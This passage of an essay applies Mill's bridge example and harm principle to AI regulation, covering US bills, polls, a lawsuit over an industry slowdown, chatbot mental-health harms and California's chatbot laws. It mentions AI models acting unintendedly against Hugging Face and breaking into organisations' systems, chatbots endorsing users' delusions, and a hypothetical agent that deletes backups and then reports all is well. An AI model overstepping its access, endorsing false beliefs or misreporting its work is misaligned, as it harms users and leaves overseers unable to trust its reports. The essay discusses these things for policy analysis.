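The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and would set no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. Both would leave the testing to independent organisations. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

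The bridge example could not justify any of the three rules, because they would still bind developers who fully understood the danger. Even the SAFE AI Act's emergency halting orders, which look most like a bystander seizing the traveller, have to be justified by protecting the public instead. If the bridge example were the justification, a developer could end an order by showing that it had understood the warning, whereas an order that protects the public can continue until the model is safe.

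The justification for a law also affects which models it should cover. Requiring approval before release would protect the public from dangerous products, but OpenAI had not released the research model involved in the Hugging Face incident. That is a reason for a law meant to protect outsiders to cover internal use, as the SAFE AI Act would. More testing would not be enough by itself, because the July incidents happened during tests. The tests would also need to be secure to protect outsiders such as Hugging Face.

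The SAFE AI Act's liability rule fits the harm principle most closely. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. An article in Noema gives the general argument that companies take more risks when other people bear the losses. It adds that under current American law, developers are liable only if they neglected a well-established precaution and the victim can prove that it would have prevented the harm. There may be no such precaution for a new kind of accident.

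### Ball's argument and the case against the rules

Dean W. Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, makes one of the clearest arguments for restricting developers to protect others. He calls himself a classical liberal, meaning roughly a libertarian who accepts that some government is necessary. In Hyperdimensional's *Before Leviathan Wakes*, he writes that he opposes almost all AI regulation, including pauses and bans, and doubts that AI will kill everyone. But he wants the state to help manage catastrophic risks, by which he means extremely damaging events that people cause by misusing advanced AI.

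He gives four reasons. Catastrophes are very bad, defending people against them is one of the main purposes of the state, and companies have too little incentive to prevent them. Finally, the national security agencies will intervene anyway once models can serve as weapons, so people who distrust the state should limit its role before it takes over.

None of these reasons concerns the developers' own good. The third is the economist's version of the harm principle. Ball illustrates it by supposing that someone uses one of Anthropic's models in a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage, when the company is worth $800 billion. Even if the victims took everything the company owned, they would recover only 16 per cent and bear the other $4.2 trillion themselves. The example also shows the limits of the SAFE AI Act's liability rule. The threat of paying for damage works well for accidents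 that a company could afford, but above that level it gives the company no further incentive, and only preventive measures can protect people.

Ball's definition of catastrophic risk is too narrow for his own argument. It covers people who misuse AI, but at Hugging Face the models acted in ways their developer did not intend, without anyone misusing them. A company that cannot pay for $5 trillion of damage has the same problem whether a criminal or a training error caused it.

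He proposes a mild remedy, in which private institutions stand between the government and the developers, because he most fears a state that keeps advanced AI for itself. That fear is also the best argument against stronger rules, since an official who can block a dangerous model can also block one that embarrasses the government. Mill had a similar worry about preventive powers.

There is already some evidence for this worry. In August 2026, five Democratic senators complained that the administration's oversight of new models was unpredictable and its standards for judging them were opaque (Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). The senators were the president's political opponents, but an approval system with unclear standards would be dangerous under any government. Published criteria and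 a right of appeal would reduce the danger but not remove it.

Critics also argue that regulation causes deaths by delaying cures. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence* (2025) complains that no other general-purpose technology has entered society with such an obsession over its risks, while people have barely thought through its benefits. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Patients like him are third parties too, and they have not agreed to a delay. Their interests are a strong reason to keep restrictions narrow and to exempt medical uses that add little danger. But the decision still does not belong to the developers, because the people who would benefit, or a body that answers to them, can weigh those benefits, as in the case of the carter who brings medicine to a village.

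Compact's *AI and the Crisis of 'Classical Liberalism'* argues that the free-market approach to AI now amounts to a top-down project to remake the world, which classical liberals are supposed to oppose. Ball made a related point in reply, that much of the Industrial Revolution, too, "was done to people rather than by them", and that it ended up for the better. He may be right about how it ended, but the people who lived through it could not know that, and a good result for their descendants does not mean they consented.

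A last objection is that American rules would not stop developers abroad. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to develop powerful AI first. Lifland disagrees about pausing, but he also thinks that very low risk probably requires international coordination, because the United States is not many years ahead of China. This objection is stronger against rules that protect third parties than against paternalism. If a bystander stops one traveller, that traveller is safe even if others cross. But if a government stops one developer and another builds the same system with less care, people outside the laboratories may be in as much danger as before, in which case the restriction is no longer justified.

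## Whether humanity as a whole could be the traveller

The bridge argument fails for a single developer partly because other people share the danger. A defender can try to repair it by making humanity as a whole the traveller. If an AI catastrophe would strike everybody, including the developers, then everybody is on the bridge and there are no bystanders. The risk is humanity's own, and since humanity does not desire to fall into the river, holding it back does not infringe its liberty.

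People sometimes talk about AI as if humanity were the traveller. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left OpenAI for Anthropic and then left the industry, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. But he was describing two companies risking everybody's lives, which is different from humanity choosing to risk its own.

Treating humanity as one traveller could weaken the case for restrictions. Mill would let a traveller cross if he knew the bridge was dangerous but harm was not certain, and much of humanity has heard the warning about AI. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. If humanity were one traveller, Mill's rule would therefore be to let it cross. There would also be no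 bystander, because everyone who could seize humanity is part of it. A restriction would be self-imposed, like a man giving a friend his car keys before he starts drinking. But in practice some people impose restrictions on others, so it matters what each person has agreed to.

### Mill's rule for groups

Mill lets groups take risks together. He argues that if one person may decide what concerns only himself, then "any number of individuals" may settle by mutual agreement what concerns them jointly and nobody else. He sets no upper limit, so in principle the group could be eight billion people. In chapter V, he adds that such an agreement presents no problem as long as nobody in the group changes their mind.

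Humanity as a whole could be the traveller only if everyone agreed to the risk and went on agreeing. Suppose twelve friends plan to sail in bad weather. The harbourmaster may warn them but not stop them. If one of them changes her mind before they leave, she can stay behind and the other eleven can still go. If she changes her mind at sea, they can't put her ashore, and the voyage is no longer something they are all choosing. When a danger threatens the whole world, nobody can stay behind, so the others cannot take the risk without imposing it on anyone who refuses.

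Mill recognises that people make binding agreements because they change their minds, and he thinks they should generally keep them. But he wants people to be able to release each other from agreements that concern no third party. He doubts that any agreements, except those about money, should allow "no liberty whatever of retractation". An agreement to build an AI system that might escape human control would allow no such liberty once the system had escaped.

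In a passage of *Principles of Political Economy* that Dworkin's early essay quotes, Mill makes an exception to the rule that people are the best judges of their own interests when someone tries to "decide irrevocably now" what will be best for him at a distant time. Mill thinks the presumption in favour of a person's judgement holds only where that judgement rests on experience, especially present experience. Nobody has experience of living alongside machines far more capable than people, so even a unanimous decision to build them would deserve less deference than usual. It is hard to know how far Mill would have taken this, because he lets a warned traveller risk his life on a bridge, and death is also irrevocable.

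### Refusers, volunteers, children and people not yet born

Humanity has made no unanimous decision. Some people refuse, such as Häggström, who wants the car stopped. Each of them still has a complaint whatever the others accept, like the quarry neighbour who would not agree to the blasting. Even if 99.9 per cent of eight billion people agreed to a risk, eight million would not have agreed.

Other people would accept the risk for the benefits. Amodei writes that he survived an early-stage cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago, and somebody with an incurable disease today might accept considerable danger for a faster cure. Suppose, with invented figures, that a woman has a 90 per cent chance of dying of her illness within ten years. Rapid AI development has a 2 per cent chance of killing everyone in that time, but is otherwise sure to cure her. It would cut her risk of death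 from 90 per cent to about 2, and raise a healthy young man's from 1 per cent to about 3.

Both may be reasoning well when she says yes and he says no. Mill holds that only the person himself can judge whether his motive for taking a risk is good enough, which makes sense for one traveller with one motive. Humanity has billions of motives, and no one can weigh them all as his own. Stopping the woman for her own good would be hard paternalism, but stopping her, or the company she is relying on, because of the danger to the young man would be protecting a third party who has not consented. Treating humanity as the traveller was supposed to make that justification unnecessary.

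Children cannot consent to the risks of AI, and roughly a quarter of people are under fifteen. Parents decide many things for their children, but Mill did not leave every decision to them. He wanted the state to require an education for every child and, if necessary, to fine a father whose child could not read. So a parent's willingness to accept the risks of AI for himself does not settle the matter for his child.

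Mill also takes account of people who do not exist when the decision is made. A marriage, he writes, may have "called third parties into existence", and the couple then have obligations to their children which they cannot cancel by agreement. He says that giving someone life without "at least the ordinary chances of a desirable existence" is a crime against that person. So adults alive today could not, even unanimously, make AI a private matter among themselves if their descendants would have to live with the results.

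This argument is stronger if people permanently lose control of their societies to AI than if everyone dies. Later generations born under AI control could complain of it, but extinction would leave no later generations to complain, and Mill's remark about children who live badly does not cover children who are never born. Future people also have an interest in the cures that a delay would postpone, and they have not agreed to the delay either.

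### What a majority vote can do

A defender might propose a vote instead of unanimity. Democracies decide how to handle most shared dangers that way, including wars and nuclear power stations, without requiring every citizen to agree. But Mill was wary of treating the majority's will as everybody's. In chapter I he observes that so-called self-government is "not the government of each by himself, but of each by all the ..."

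People have good reasons to obey a law they voted against. Somebody has to decide, each voter had an equal say, and the losers can try to change the law later. None of these reasons implies that the losers agreed to it. A pacifist who pays her taxes during a war accepts the government's authority to collect them, but she has not agreed to the war. Similarly, a majority could give authority to a law that allowed a dangerous AI project, but each person who voted no would still face a danger that other people had chosen.

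Those voters can therefore insist that the risk be very small or that they share in the benefits. It would be strange to ask either of people who were merely respecting their choice. The vote also has less authority than usual, since nobody could repeal the decision after a catastrophe. And no world electorate exists. American adults make up about one in thirty of the world's people, so even a unanimous vote among them could not accept a global risk for everyone else.

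Under the harm principle, a legislature may protect people from a danger that others impose on them, and it does not need the consent of those who impose it. A majority can therefore authorise restrictions on AI developers even though humanity is not a single traveller with a single will.

### What Americans tell pollsters

Recent surveys suggest that most Americans would vote for something of the kind. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 US adults, conducted between 24 and 28 September 2026 by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC. The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points. Majorities of both parties, 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans, thought AI was developing too quickly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders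 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 adults told the pollsters it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half gave the same importance to promoting innovation.

Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found much the same in February. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asked Americans about "superhuman AI" after giving them definitions and questions about its benefits and risks.

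| Survey | What it asked US adults | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Labow, for AP-NORC, September 2026 | How fast is AI developing in the US? | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | How fast is AI advancing? | Too quickly 63%, about right 19%, too slowly 2%, not sure 16% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Which of four options should US AI companies follow? | Stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated 30%, slow down 47% |
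| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Should AI companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if that slows development? | Support 86%, oppose 9% |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Should anyone develop superhuman AI? | Not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never 64% |

The poll results on the pace of AI are consistent enough to trust. When YouGov (2026) asked in early May, 71 per cent thought AI was moving too fast, and in a similar poll about three weeks later only 1 per cent thought it was moving too slowly. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a study in which over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligence.

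Opinions about what to do depend much more on how the question is asked. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until AI is proven safe. Quinnipiac also offered slowing down as an option, and only 30 per cent chose to stop. The surveys were a year apart, but the extra option probably explains much of the difference. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from September 2026, likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Forced choices can also make support look firmer than it is. In June, AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies, and mandatory safety standards beat every alternative. A legislator can learn from this which policy voters prefer, but not how much they would give up for it.

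A poll like this is evidence of opinion, not consent. The 2,140 people in the AP-NORC sample can show roughly what 270 million adults think, but they cannot agree to anything on the others' behalf. Nor did they accept or refuse any particular risk. Someone who thinks the pace of AI is "about right" has not agreed to a 1 per cent chance of dying. Respondents also could not stop AI development by telling a pollster it was moving too fast, whereas a patient can stop surgery by refusing consent.

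Polls can disprove a claim of unanimity, though they cannot establish one. If 64 per cent of a country thinks AI is developing too fast, AI developers cannot plausibly claim that everyone has accepted the present pace. But a government that slowed AI down could not tell the 8 per cent who want it to go faster, about twenty million American adults, that it was only doing what they desired.

### Slowing down together

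A second repair keeps the developers as the travellers and changes what stops them from turning back. Perhaps each of them would rather go slower but would lose too much by slowing down alone. If so, a law that slowed them all would help them do what they already want.

Mill makes this argument in *Principles of Political Economy*, and Dworkin's early essay uses it to explain why a legal limit of forty working hours a week need not be paternalistic. Workers may all prefer shorter hours, yet each may gain by working longer while the rest keep to the limit. Mill writes that some laws do not overrule people's judgement of their own interest but "give effect to that judgment". People cannot act on it "except by concert", or together, and their agreement will not hold unless the law backs it. The law forces each worker to do what he wants everyone to do, himself included.

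In a simple model of how this could apply to AI, two developers each choose whether to slow down or race. The numbers are one developer's own ratings of how good each result is for it.

| | The other slows down | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| It slows down | 3 | 0 |
| It races | 4 | 1 |

A developer gains a point by racing, whatever the other does. So both race and get 1 point each, although both would prefer the 3 points they would each get if both slowed down. Now suppose a law takes 2 points from anyone who races. Racing is then worth 2 if the other slows down and minus 1 if it doesn't, so slowing down is better in both cases. Each developer ends up with 3 points instead of 1, so each has good reason to vote for the penalty even though it applies to them.

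The penalty is necessary only if racing alone is the best outcome for a developer. If each developer fears the technology so much that racing alone is worth only 2, it will slow down as long as it is confident the other will too. Good monitoring might then be enough. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, seems to have had something like this in mind when he signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July statement by employees of AI companies. He wrote that it helps establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be needed, and that he would like the companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

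The statement closely describes Mill's problem. It warns that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI, and that the world lacks the tools to deliberately control the pace of frontier AI development as a whole. Its signatories spoke for themselves, not for their employers. But on 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace, and within nine hours the four biggest AI companies had endorsed slowing down, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). If their leaders meant it, a law that slowed all four companies would not overrule their judgement.

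### The antitrust suit

Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in a federal court in California. They claimed that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down, which would make the subscriptions worth less (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). As evidence, they cited the leaders' public replies to Amodei and the July statement's sentence about competitive pressure. It is for the court to decide whether several executives made an agreement by publicly endorsing the same idea.

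The plaintiffs object to a private agreement among competitors. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. The case strengthens Mill's point about the law, because without legal backing a joint slowdown may be illegal as well as fragile. Amodei had anticipated this problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements but did not think it had to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting work.

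The suit also exposes a weakness in the argument from concert, since any cartel could use it. Bakers who all want higher bread prices but each fear being undercut could ask the law to give effect to their judgement. The law should refuse, because their customers would pay for it. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would give the most powerful companies in history an antitrust exemption, because they might collude and stifle competition.

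The forty-hour week affects employers and customers too, so the workers' wish cannot be the whole case for it either. The argument from concert shows that a law does not override the people who want to be bound by it, but not that the law is fair to everyone else. If AI development slows, subscribers may lose some of what they pay for, and patients may wait longer for treatments. The developers' case differs from the bakers' because slowing down might protect the public from serious harm, a reason that doesn't depend on what the developers want.

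### The developer who does not want the rule

Mill's argument from concert also covers only people who share the judgement that the law puts into effect. In his early essay, Dworkin says the benefit must be "recognized as such by all concerned". The four companies agreed on a slower pace, but not on a specific limit. Anthropic chose its 14-day waiting period for itself, so a law requiring everyone to wait 14 days could fairly be said to put Anthropic's judgement into effect, but a law imposing the pause Lifland wants could not, because Amodei opposes a pause.

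Some developers want no slowdown at all. Suppose a fifth company thinks the danger is exaggerated and intends to take the lead while the others wait. A law that binds this company would overrule its judgement, not give effect to it. But if the law leaves the company free, the other four face the same pressure as before, and the slowdown may collapse.

The four might argue that the fifth company harms them by taking advantage of their restraint. Mill would not accept this as a reason to stop the fifth. He thinks society should interfere in a competition, such as the competitive examination, only when the winner has used fraud, treachery or force, and a company that never promised to slow down has used none of these.

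Mill's argument supports legal help for the four companies that want to slow down. The government could give them a waiver to talk to each other, and could enforce an agreement they signed, as long as it did not sacrifice the interests of their customers or the public. A general law, like the bills before Congress, would also bind the fifth company, and that would have to be justified by the danger its work creates for people who have not agreed to it. If that danger were slight, the other four companies' desire to slow down would not justify forcing the fifth to do so.

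## What the example still shows about AI

Most people who take risks with AI are not developers. They are adults who ask a chatbot about their symptoms, their marriages or their savings, and if the advice is bad, they usually suffer for it themselves. Some use companion apps, which are chatbots that play the part of a friend or a lover. These users resemble Mill's traveller much more than any AI company does, because the person who chooses also bears the danger. (There are exceptions. A man who follows a chatbot's advice about his daughter's medicine is carrying a child across the bridge.)

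### Warnings for adults

Mill's rule is to warn such users and then let them choose. Suppose a woman knows that a companion app may leave her lonelier in the long run, but keeps using it because it helps her get through the evenings. Only she can judge whether that reason is good enough.

Mill's label on the poison bottle is the obvious model for the warning, since it gives the buyer information he "cannot wish not to know". The same reasoning supports telling people that they are talking to a machine. Someone who confides in a chatbot, thinking it is a person, is mistaken about an important fact and would almost certainly want to know it.

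Mill's example gives less support to repeating the notice that a chatbot is an AI. A woman who has chosen a simulated boyfriend already knows he is software, so further reminders give her no new information. She may well not want to hear them every evening, just as a theatregoer doesn't want to be reminded during the play that Hamlet is an actor.

Dworkin would not call a compulsory notice paternalistic. In his early essay, he says that truth-in-advertising and food and drug laws are not paternalistic, because they only force the disclosure of information that rational people presumably want. He thinks it stretches the point "beyond good sense" to complain that a borrower who must be told the true interest rate loses the liberty to apply for a loan without knowing it. A law against very high interest rates is different, because it stops people who know the rate and would borrow anyway. Similarly,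 it would be paternalistic to close a companion app to informed adults for their own good, but not to make the app disclose its risks.

A label also has to be true, and researchers are only beginning to find out how chatbots affect their users. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one. Of these users, 84.4 per cent said they used AI mainly for productivity. Those who stopped for fourteen days became less lonely than those who stopped for one (p = 0.03), met more people in person and spent more time socialising. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after they went back to AI. Some said they had asked people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to a chatbot.

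Few users would expect to become lonelier by getting help with a spreadsheet, so this risk is a good candidate for a warning. But the evidence is a single trial with a p-value of 0.03, which is only moderately strong. Mill's label, by contrast, states something that chemists already know. A government could publicise the finding and pay for a larger trial before it forced companies to print a warning.

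The evidence about companions is weaker, at least on cause and effect. Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reports that 68 per cent had asked AI for advice and 33 per cent had used it as a companion. Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness. The researchers could not tell whether lonely people turn to AI, whether AI affects their social lives, or whether something else explains both.

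*New youth study points beyond phones in New York’s mental health debate* (2026) gives more detail on the survey's design. The survey ran from 28 May to 21 August 2026 and had 15,925 respondents. In 14 of the countries, Gallup used non-random online samples, so the percentages may not hold for all young people there. In the other two, it interviewed random samples face to face.

About 93 per cent of respondents had a close friend in person, and 33 per cent used AI companions. Even if everyone without such a friend used a companion, they would account for only 7 of the 33 percentage points, so nearly four in five companion users would still have a close friend in person. (This estimate is rough because the 93 per cent is a median across countries.) Labelling AI companions as a cause of loneliness would therefore go well beyond the evidence, as would assuming that their users have nobody else.

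Mill does allow more than labels when sellers profit from excess. He calls drink dealers' interest in promoting intemperance "a real evil" that justifies state restrictions and demands for guarantees. *AI in Psychotherapy* raises a similar concern that chatbots are eager to please because this keeps users coming back. But Mill would not limit the number of pubs just to reduce temptation, because he thought this treated working people as children. He would probably have accepted a rule against programming an AI companion to plead with users not to log off, but not a daily time limit for every adult.

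### Children and users in crisis

Gallup's respondents include both children and adults, whom Mill treats differently. He lets the law set the age of adulthood. Where that age is 18, others may keep a 15-year-old away from a companion app for her own good, but may only warn a 22-year-old who uses it in the same way. Some 15-year-olds are more sensible than some 22-year-olds, but a fixed age at least prevents officials from deciding person by person who counts as an adult.

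Mill's other exceptions cover adults who are delirious, or too excited or absorbed to reflect. Some chatbot users are in one of these states. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07 per cent show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If ChatGPT has 900 million weekly users, the figure in *AI in Psychotherapy*, these shares are about 1.35 million and 630,000 people, with some overlap.

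OpenAI warns that such conversations are hard to detect and that its estimates may change significantly. The estimates also don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, because with so many users, many would be in crisis in any given week even if chatbots did not exist.

Medical records give a different view. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched notes written between December 2022 and April 2026 on 215,712 mental-health patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville. They found 28 patients, or 0.013 per cent, whose use of a chatbot had worsened their psychosis. The chatbot seemed to amplify existing symptoms in 18 of these patients and to bring on symptoms in only 3, who had previously been healthy.

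Their figure is hardly comparable with OpenAI's estimates, though they write that it "converges" with them. OpenAI counted users who showed signs of illness in a single week, whether or not the chatbot made them worse. The hospital study counted patients over more than three years, and could find only those whose clinicians had mentioned AI in their notes. The true number of such patients is probably higher than 28.

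Seventeen of the 28 were having their first psychotic episode. This matters for Mill's rule because a person who has never been psychotic has no reason to think that a warning about delusions applies to him. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 185 accounts of mental-health harm linked to chatbots, 95 from users themselves and 90 from relatives, partners and others. In 40.5 per cent of the accounts, the user had lost insight, meaning he no longer recognised that he was unwell. Delusions appeared in 102 accounts, and in 50 of those the chatbot had endorsed the false belief. People who answer a survey about harm are not typical users, so these figures do not show how common such cases are. They do help to explain why a warning label can fail, because a man who is sure that he has made a great discovery, and whose chatbot agrees, will assume the label is meant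 for somebody else.

A warning can also come too early. According to *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a minority of users seem to drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks. Mill's traveller hears the shout just before he steps onto the bridge, but a chatbot user may have read the warning in January, when he was well, and be in danger in March. Somebody or something therefore has to notice the change during the conversations. *DelusionEval* (2026) found that current chatbots still behave in ways characteristic of delusional spirals, so companies cannot assume that newer models have solved the problem.

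What a company may do when it notices depends on how sure it is. Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of users with signs of suicidal intent and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everybody else. These rates are invented, but OpenAI's estimate implies that 1,500 of every million weekly users show such signs. The detector would flag 1,350 of them and 9,985 other users, so only about 12 per cent of those flagged would be true cases. OpenAI likewise notes that tests for rare diseases can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

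Asking a user whether he is safe, or showing him a crisis line number, places very little burden on the other 88 per cent, while sending the police to their homes would place a heavy one on them. A company whose only evidence is a flag should therefore begin with a question, as Dworkin's soft paternalist stops the traveller to find out what he knows. Refusing to help somebody plan his death needs even less justification, because the company only withholds its help and uses no force.

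Cutting a person off from a chatbot completely is riskier than it looks. Mill's traveller is safe from the river once he is back on the bank, but someone who is thinking of suicide is no safer just because he can't open an app. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) studies people with suicidal thoughts and other mental-health concerns who use chatbots for emotional support. Its title suggests that some of them might prefer a machine to a friend because they don't want to burden anyone. Closing such a person's account could remove the only emotional support he is willing to seek.

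Applying Mill's word "absorption" to anyone who spends a lot of time with a chatbot would also stretch it too far. Anthropic found severe potential for distorting a user's view of reality in about 1 in 1,300 conversations with Claude, according to The Decoder. In one of the study's examples, a person asks whether their partner is manipulative, and Claude might agree without asking further questions. That would be bad advice, but the person could still think about it, ignore it or ask a friend. Under Mill's rule, such users should get a warning and perhaps a better chatbot.

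### California's chatbot laws

California has passed two laws that apply these ideas to companion chatbots. SB 243 has been in force since 1 January 2026. SB 1119 is known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT (Lecher 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). OpenAI supported SB 1119, and the governor signed it on 10 September 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of its duties begin in July 2027.

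Both laws define a companion chatbot by what it can do. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that a chatbot counts if it gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. They expect this definition to include some general-purpose chatbots as well as apps marketed as companions.

| Provision | In force? | How it fits Mill's rules |
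|---|---|---|
| Tell users that the chatbot is not human, if a reasonable person would be misled | Yes | Informs |
| State that companion chatbots may not be suitable for minors | Yes | Informs |
| Refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service | Yes | Informs people whose judgement may be impaired |
| Offer no companion chatbot without a protocol to prevent suicide and self-harm content | Yes | Protects people with impaired judgement, but goes further for other adults |
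| Remind known minors to take a break every three hours, and take steps to keep sexual content from them | Yes | Protects children |
| Turn off lasting memory by default for children, and limit their time | From July 2027 | Protects children |
| Assess the risks to children before releasing a chatbot | From July 2027 | Establishes the facts, for children's sake |
| Determine every user's age, or give everyone the protections meant for children | From 2027 | Goes further, because it burdens adults |

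The rule that operators must tell users they are talking to a machine closely resembles Mill's label. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, the notice is required only where a reasonable person would otherwise be misled, so the woman with the simulated boyfriend may never see it. The three-hour reminders would be hard to defend for her, but the law requires them only for users the operator knows are minors. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* adds that operators must publish their safety protocols and report each year how many users they referred to crisis services. This gives the public some evidence about a danger that, so far, the companies have mostly measured themselves.

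The ban on operating without a self-harm protocol covers calm adults too. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, an operator without such a protocol must prevent its chatbot from engaging with users at all. A novelist researching a suicide may therefore get no help from the chatbot. She is competent and in no danger, so neither the warning rule nor Mill's exceptions justify the restriction in her case. The better defence is that a chatbot often can't tell her from someone in crisis, and that a rule protecting that person burdens her little, since she can read about the subject elsewhere. Mill accepts a similar trade-off when he requires poison sellers to record innocent buyers' details because of what other buyers might do. But his register protects potential murder victims, while the chatbot rule mainly protects users from themselves, so its justification depends on their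 judgement being impaired.

The age rule in Adam's Law is a harder case. Eichen and Leong explain that an operator can mostly rely on an age bracket that a phone's operating system collects and passes on, but not in a web browser, where asking users their age will not be enough. Proposed regulations would let operators estimate age from a user's face, check government identification or use cryptographic methods that reveal nothing else about the user.

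Mill opposed requiring a doctor's certificate from everyone who buys poison, because it would make the purchase "sometimes impossible, always expensive" for people with a legitimate use. A signal from a phone is a much lighter burden. An identity check may not be lighter for an adult who has no papers or who wants to discuss something he would never put his name to. If an operator avoids the checks by giving everybody the children's version, adults lose features that they could safely use. These restrictions on adults have to be justified by the protection of other people, in this case children, and not by the adults' own good. Legislators therefore have to weigh how much the restrictions protect children against how much they burden everyone else.

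Mill lets others protect a child against her own actions, but that doesn't mean every way of doing so makes her safer. Lecher writes that operators will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. On Eichen and Leong's reading, the operator may instead give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. That option is worth having because some children are in danger from their parents.

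### A developer who does not know of a defect

AI developers know that their technology is dangerous in general, but a developer that doesn't know about a particular fault resembles Mill's traveller. Anthropic, for example, learned that its models had broken into three organisations' systems only when it went back through its records.

Suppose university researchers are testing a company's AI agent. They find that when it is told to free up disk space, it also deletes the backups and then reports that all is well. It does this every time in fifty trials. The company doesn't know about the problem and has scheduled the same command on its own storage for noon. It is now 11:50, and nobody at the company is answering the phone. The firm that rents the company its computers can suspend the job.

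On Mill's reasoning, the firm may suspend the job. The researchers have established the danger, the company is unaware of it, there is no time to warn anyone, and the company does not want to lose its backups. As with the traveller, holding the job back for an hour deprives the company of nothing it wants. If somebody at the company picks up the phone, this justification no longer applies, because the researchers can warn that person instead.

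If the fault appears in only five of the fifty trials, the case is less clear. Read literally, Mill would allow only a warning. On the soft-paternalist reading, the firm may still delay the job until the company knows about the fault.

It is harder to say when a company has been informed than when a person has. The people who control the job need to have the finding, with enough detail to repeat the test themselves. An email to a general inbox is not enough, nor is telling a junior engineer who cannot stop the job. Informing the right people might take a few hours, or a day or two if the fault is complicated. That time does not include the weeks the company may need to repair the agent, because a halt that long would no longer serve to inform anyone.

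Once the company understands the finding, it may decide to go ahead anyway, perhaps because it has copies of everything elsewhere or believes that the researchers tested an old version. If only its own files are at stake, it should be free to run the command and risk losing them.

Now suppose that the files are hospital records. The company hears about the fault, decides that a delay would cost too much, and wants to continue. Because the company now knows the risk, the bridge example no longer gives a reason to stop it. Any further halt has to be justified by the danger to the patients, who have not agreed to the risk. Even then, an official might find that a narrower measure is enough, such as removing the agent's ability to delete files.

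The danger to the patients could have justified the halt from the beginning, but the bridge example adds a reason that the company itself can hardly dispute. Even someone who thinks that governments should never regulate AI would want to know about the backups before noon. That makes it easier to act quickly, before anybody has settled how large the risk to the patients is or who is to blame for it. This reason justifies only a short halt, though, and a regulator who wants a longer one should not present it as a favour to the company.

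### Which lessons carry over

Mill uses the bridge to illustrate a more general claim, that it is "a proper office of public authority to guard against accidents". If officials may protect a man from an accident he walks into by himself, they may certainly try to protect third parties who had no part in causing one. This is a useful reply to anyone who thinks the state should only punish AI companies after something has gone wrong. But it doesn't show which precautions are worth taking, and Mill's warning that preventive powers are easy to abuse applies equally to AI.

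A second lesson, that people should establish the facts before they use force, applies to AI in a weaker form. Stopping the traveller by force is justified only if the bridge is certain to fall, but when the danger is to others, a probability of damage can be enough. Suppose an inspector sees cracks in a bridge but cannot tell how serious they are. If one man wants to cross and nobody is below, the inspector should tell him about the cracks. If there are boats underneath, the inspector may reasonably close the bridge for the night while engineers examine it, even though they may find it sound.

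Most of the evidence about the dangers of frontier AI is inside the companies that develop it. If a government had to prove the danger before it could do anything, a developer could avoid restrictions by refusing to let anyone examine its models. Mill's requirement to establish the facts is therefore a reason to let outsiders test the models before anyone considers stronger measures. An official who bans a model without testing it ignores this requirement as much as a developer who releases one without testing it.

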